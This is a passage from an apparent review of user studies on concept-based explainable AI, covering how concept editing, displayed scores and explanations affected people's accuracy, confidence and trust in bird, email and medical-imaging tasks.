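Furby and colleagues' participants edited concepts with sliders that accepted any value between 0 and 1, while Bogani and colleagues' participants clicked a box to switch a concept on or off. Bogani and colleagues object that intermediate values make little sense for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, and may have added noise. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) argues for intermediate values on the grounds that the model already works with probabilities, so a user who is unsure about a feature can enter a probability too.

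On-off boxes are easier to use, but they hide part of the calculation. Bogani and colleagues' model gives each concept a value between −1 and 1, and the display showed only whether it counted as detected. Suppose that striped chest has a weight of +1 (towards Savannah) and warm eyebrow a weight of −1, and ignore the other four concepts:

| | Striped chest | Warm eyebrow | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
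| Bird A | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 | Savannah |
| Bird B | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | Le Conte's |

Both birds would have the same two blue boxes but get different labels, and the instructions warned participants that this could happen. A CBM's last step is simple enough to display in full, but the designers left out part of it here to keep the screen readable.

A simple last step can also make the effects of edits easier to follow. In Panigrahi and colleagues' study of interactive mock-ups, 11 of the 24 participants struggled to work out what their edits to a bird had done, because the effects depended on one another. In a CBM with a weighted sum, each concept adds its own amount to the score regardless of the others. But Bogani and colleagues' participants saw only the resulting label, so an edit too small to change the label would have seemed to have no effect.

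### Confidence and trust

Concepts had little effect on people's confidence. For emails, confidence was the same in all four groups. For birds, people with editable concepts were more confident than people with no support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label.

Participants rated their trust in the model on eight statements, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups that had its help. After excluding the non-editors, Bogani and colleagues found a difference on one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. People who had edited concepts agreed with it less than people who saw only the label, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds on a seven-point scale. Chance is a less likely explanation because the difference appeared on the same statement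 in both studies, but self-selection could again be responsible. Slightly lower trust may be appropriate, since the model was wrong about one item in five and the editors had seen some of its mistakes.

The researchers also looked at whether visible concept errors led people to reject correct labels. With fixed concepts, each error lowered the odds that a participant would follow a correct label by an estimated 28%, while with editable concepts there was no such drop. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but the 28% drop was not significant on its own (p = 0.415). This is weak evidence that people distrust a label when the reason given for it is obviously wrong, although such distrust would make sense.

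### Concepts and heatmaps in medical decisions

Bogani and colleagues did not show heatmaps to any group, so their studies test whether concepts are worth adding to a label. They cannot show that concepts help more than a post-hoc explanation would. Their materials are public, so other researchers could add a group that sees heatmaps and another that sees concepts from a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary network.

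Most of the other evidence comes from medicine. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested a by-design model that scores lung nodules on features that radiologists use. Six radiologists saw its prediction alone, with the feature scores, or with the scores and matching prototypes. *Proto-Caps*, which presents the model, describes the explanations as persuasive because they made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right and more likely to be wrong when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, but, as in the first melanoma study, such explanations did not help experts tell good advice from bad.

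In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They conclude that heatmaps and similar methods often improve clinicians' opinion of a system but rarely their diagnoses, and that explanations based on concepts or example cases look more promising. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons graded 82.5% of brain tumours correctly when working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and heatmaps. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the effect, much as the label did for Bogani and colleagues' participants.

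The review's case for concept explanations is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Only six of the 51 studies used them, compared with 37 for heatmaps and related methods. The largest of the six involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who found explanations of fetal ultrasound images useful about three-quarters of the time, but the review does not list it among the studies that measured decisions. The review also discusses Gallée and colleagues' result in its section on heatmaps and related methods, although their study used concept scores and prototypes as explanations. Moving that result to the section on concepts would make the record of concept explanations look less favourable.

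Ud Din and colleagues found few direct comparisons between types of explanation, and they consider studies of prostate scans the most informative. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places, and a companion study found that such explanations did not help radiologists detect more lesions. In a third, seven radiologists using interactive concept explanations scored the scans more accurately. These results favour concept explanations, but the studies had different designs and no more than ten radiologists each, so differences in the models or the readers could explain the results as easily as the type of explanation.
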